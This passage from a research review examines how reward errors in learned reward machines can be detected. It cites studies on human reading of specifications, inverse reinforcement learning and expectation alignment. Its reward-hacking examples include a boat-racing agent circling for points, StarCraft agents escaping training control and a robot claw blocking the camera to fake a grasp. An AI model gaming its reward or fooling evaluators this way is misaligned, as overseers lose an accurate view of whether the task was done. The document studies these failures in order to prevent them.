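No study appears to have tested whether people can find a reward error by reading a learned machine. The closest evidence, from other kinds of specification, is discouraging. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) gave 62 people specifications in signal temporal logic, a language for constraints over time. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met a specification would win a game of capture the flag, some could lose, or no plan could meet it.

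Participants answered correctly 45% of the time on average. They tended to approve specifications, so they did well on valid ones and poorly on those that allowed a loss. Translating the formulas into English or drawing them as decision trees made no significant difference. People who knew formal methods did better but were often overconfident. The formulas had 17 to 49 symbols, so a three-state machine may be easier to read. But a reward with a forgotten penalty also permits a bad outcome, and participants tended to approve specifications that did so. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called formal specifications interpretable and found that none had tested this on people.

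### Flawed rewards and loopholes in the environment

*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, August 2026), a collection of 26 anecdotes about unexpected AI behaviour, divides reward hacking into two overlapping categories: cases where the reward itself is flawed, and cases where the reward is reasonable but the agent exploits a bug or a missing constraint in the environment.

The boat-racing game *CoastRunners* had a flawed reward. The agent earned points for hitting targets, so it circled in a lagoon where three targets kept reappearing. It scored about 20% more than human players without finishing the race. A reward machine learned from this game would contain a loop that gives points for every target, which might alert a reader to the flaw. But the same loop would be harmless on a track where the agent could hit each target only once. Dharna and colleagues conclude that analysing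 the reward without the environment isn't enough.

A loophole may never appear in the learned machine. Suppose a bug in the coffee simulator gives the agent coffee when it bumps into one wall. The label for the bump is blank, as it is for any other wall, but the agent then earns 1 at the office. Another episode can have the same labels and a reward of 0, so no machine fits both. As with a missing event or a faulty sensor, the designer would see only a solver that never finishes, and would have to replay the conflicting episodes to find the bug. A learner that tolerates contradictions, such as Prob-IRM, might treat a rare exploit as noise.

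Some loopholes don't cause contradictions. In one *StarCraft II* experiment, agents were supposed to learn to win small battles, but they learned to leave the area where the training software controlled them. The game's built-in AI then took over and fought for them. If the vocabulary contains only "battle won", a machine that rewards this event fits every trace and looks correct.

Independent event detectors can help expose a wrong reward. In another experiment, people judged from a single camera view whether a robot claw had grasped an object, and the robot learned to hold the claw between the camera and the object so that it appeared to grasp it. A detector that used the same camera could make the same mistake, but a touch sensor in the claw would show that some rewarded traces contained no grasp.

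Whether a failure counts as a flawed reward or a loophole can depend on how people fix it. The *StarCraft* researchers changed the environment, but Dharna and colleagues note that they would have classified the case as a flawed reward if the fix had been a penalty. In the coffee task, the designer could penalise broken decorations or put a barrier around them.

### Whether demonstrations avoid the problem

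Demonstrations don't depend on the reward code, so they can contain information that the code lacks. An expert who walks around every decoration gives the learner evidence that decorations matter. Whether this evidence affects the learned reward depends on how much of the machine a person has already specified.

In *A Hierarchical Bayesian Approach to Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machine* (Zhou and Li, 2022), a person writes the machine's states and the conditions on its edges but leaves the reward amounts blank. (Krug and Neider use the name "symbolic reward machine" for a different model.) The person can also add constraints on the amounts, for example that the penalty for dropping an unused key must at least cancel the reward for picking it up. The algorithm fills in the amounts from ten demonstrations. It trains an agent with the current best amounts, trains a neural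 network to distinguish the agent's behaviour from the expert's, and adjusts the amounts towards the rewards the network implies.

In one task, the agent must search behind doors for a key, unlock another room, drop the key and pick up an object. A constant bonus for opening doors encourages the agent to keep opening them. Zhou and Li designed a machine that counts opened doors and stops giving bonuses before their total exceeds the reward for finding the key. When the agent finds the key, the machine deducts the bonuses it has given. Agents made no progress after 5 million steps with an ordinary hand-written reward machine, but they learned the task with the new machine and the inferred reward amounts.

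The demonstrations helped, since agents in a larger version of the task failed with three sets of random amounts that met the constraints. But the method also needed human guidance. It failed on two of the three tasks tested when it had no constraints, and succeeded when the constraints fixed only whether each amount was positive or negative. The person who designed the machine provided the protection against opening doors forever. If that person had forgotten the decorations in the coffee task, no edge would include ∗, and the expert's detours could not add such an edge.

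A learner that also infers the machine's structure could learn from the detours, but it has to know which options the expert was choosing between. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) studies learners that are wrong about those options. For example, an expert might take a six-step route that breaks a decoration because it doesn't know about an eight-step route that avoids the decoration. A learner that assumes the expert knew both routes would conclude that breaking the decoration is less bad than taking two extra steps.

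In one simulated grid, the demonstrator considered only routes that ended at the goal and chose a long one that crossed lava. The learner assumed the demonstrator had also considered staying out of the lava without reaching the goal, and it inferred a badly wrong reward. In the worst case, a learner can infer the opposite of the true reward. But in tests with random sets of options, the median loss was zero because the errors often didn't change the best policy.

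### When the designer is wrong about the environment

The designer may have left out the penalty deliberately, believing that a barrier keeps the agent away from the decorations. The learned machine then matches the one the designer would have written, so comparing them doesn't reveal the mistake. Mechergui and Sreedharan (2024), in *Expectation Alignment*, treat a reward as an attempt to produce certain behaviour in the environment as the designer imagines it. They call the reward misspecified if an optimal policy in the real environment can violate one of the designer's expectations. For example, the robot might visit a state that the designer wanted it to avoid but left out of the reward, thinking the robot couldn't reach it.

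In their simplest example, one switch leads to a safe state and another to an unsafe one, but the designer believes the reverse. The reward depends only on which switch the robot presses. A designer checking a learned machine would therefore approve a reward for pressing the unsafe switch and reject one for pressing the safe switch. Adding an event for reaching the safe state would avoid this problem, because the machine could then reward reaching that state, whichever switch led there.

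Mechergui and Sreedharan give the robot a model of the designer's beliefs about the environment. The robot works out which states every optimal policy would visit in the environment the designer imagines, and treats them as possible goals. It treats the states that no optimal policy would visit as possibly forbidden. It then looks for a policy in the real environment that visits all the possible goals and avoids all the possibly forbidden states. If there isn't one, it asks the designer about individual states. In the coffee task, no optimal policy would cross the decorated cells if the barrier existed, so the robot would avoid them or ask about them, even if ∗ were missing from the vocabulary.

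In tests on five types of grid with up to 144 cells, the robot asked between 1.4 and 14.25 questions on average, depending on the grid's type and size, and took less than four minutes. A baseline that inferred a single reward and never asked questions violated between about one and six expectations on average. But a program that knew the correct answers answered the questions in place of the designer, so the tests don't show how well people would answer.

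The framework does not cover coding errors, such as a bug in the reward function. Comparing a learned machine with the intended one is better suited to these errors, because a designer who understands the environment perfectly may still not know what the code rewards.
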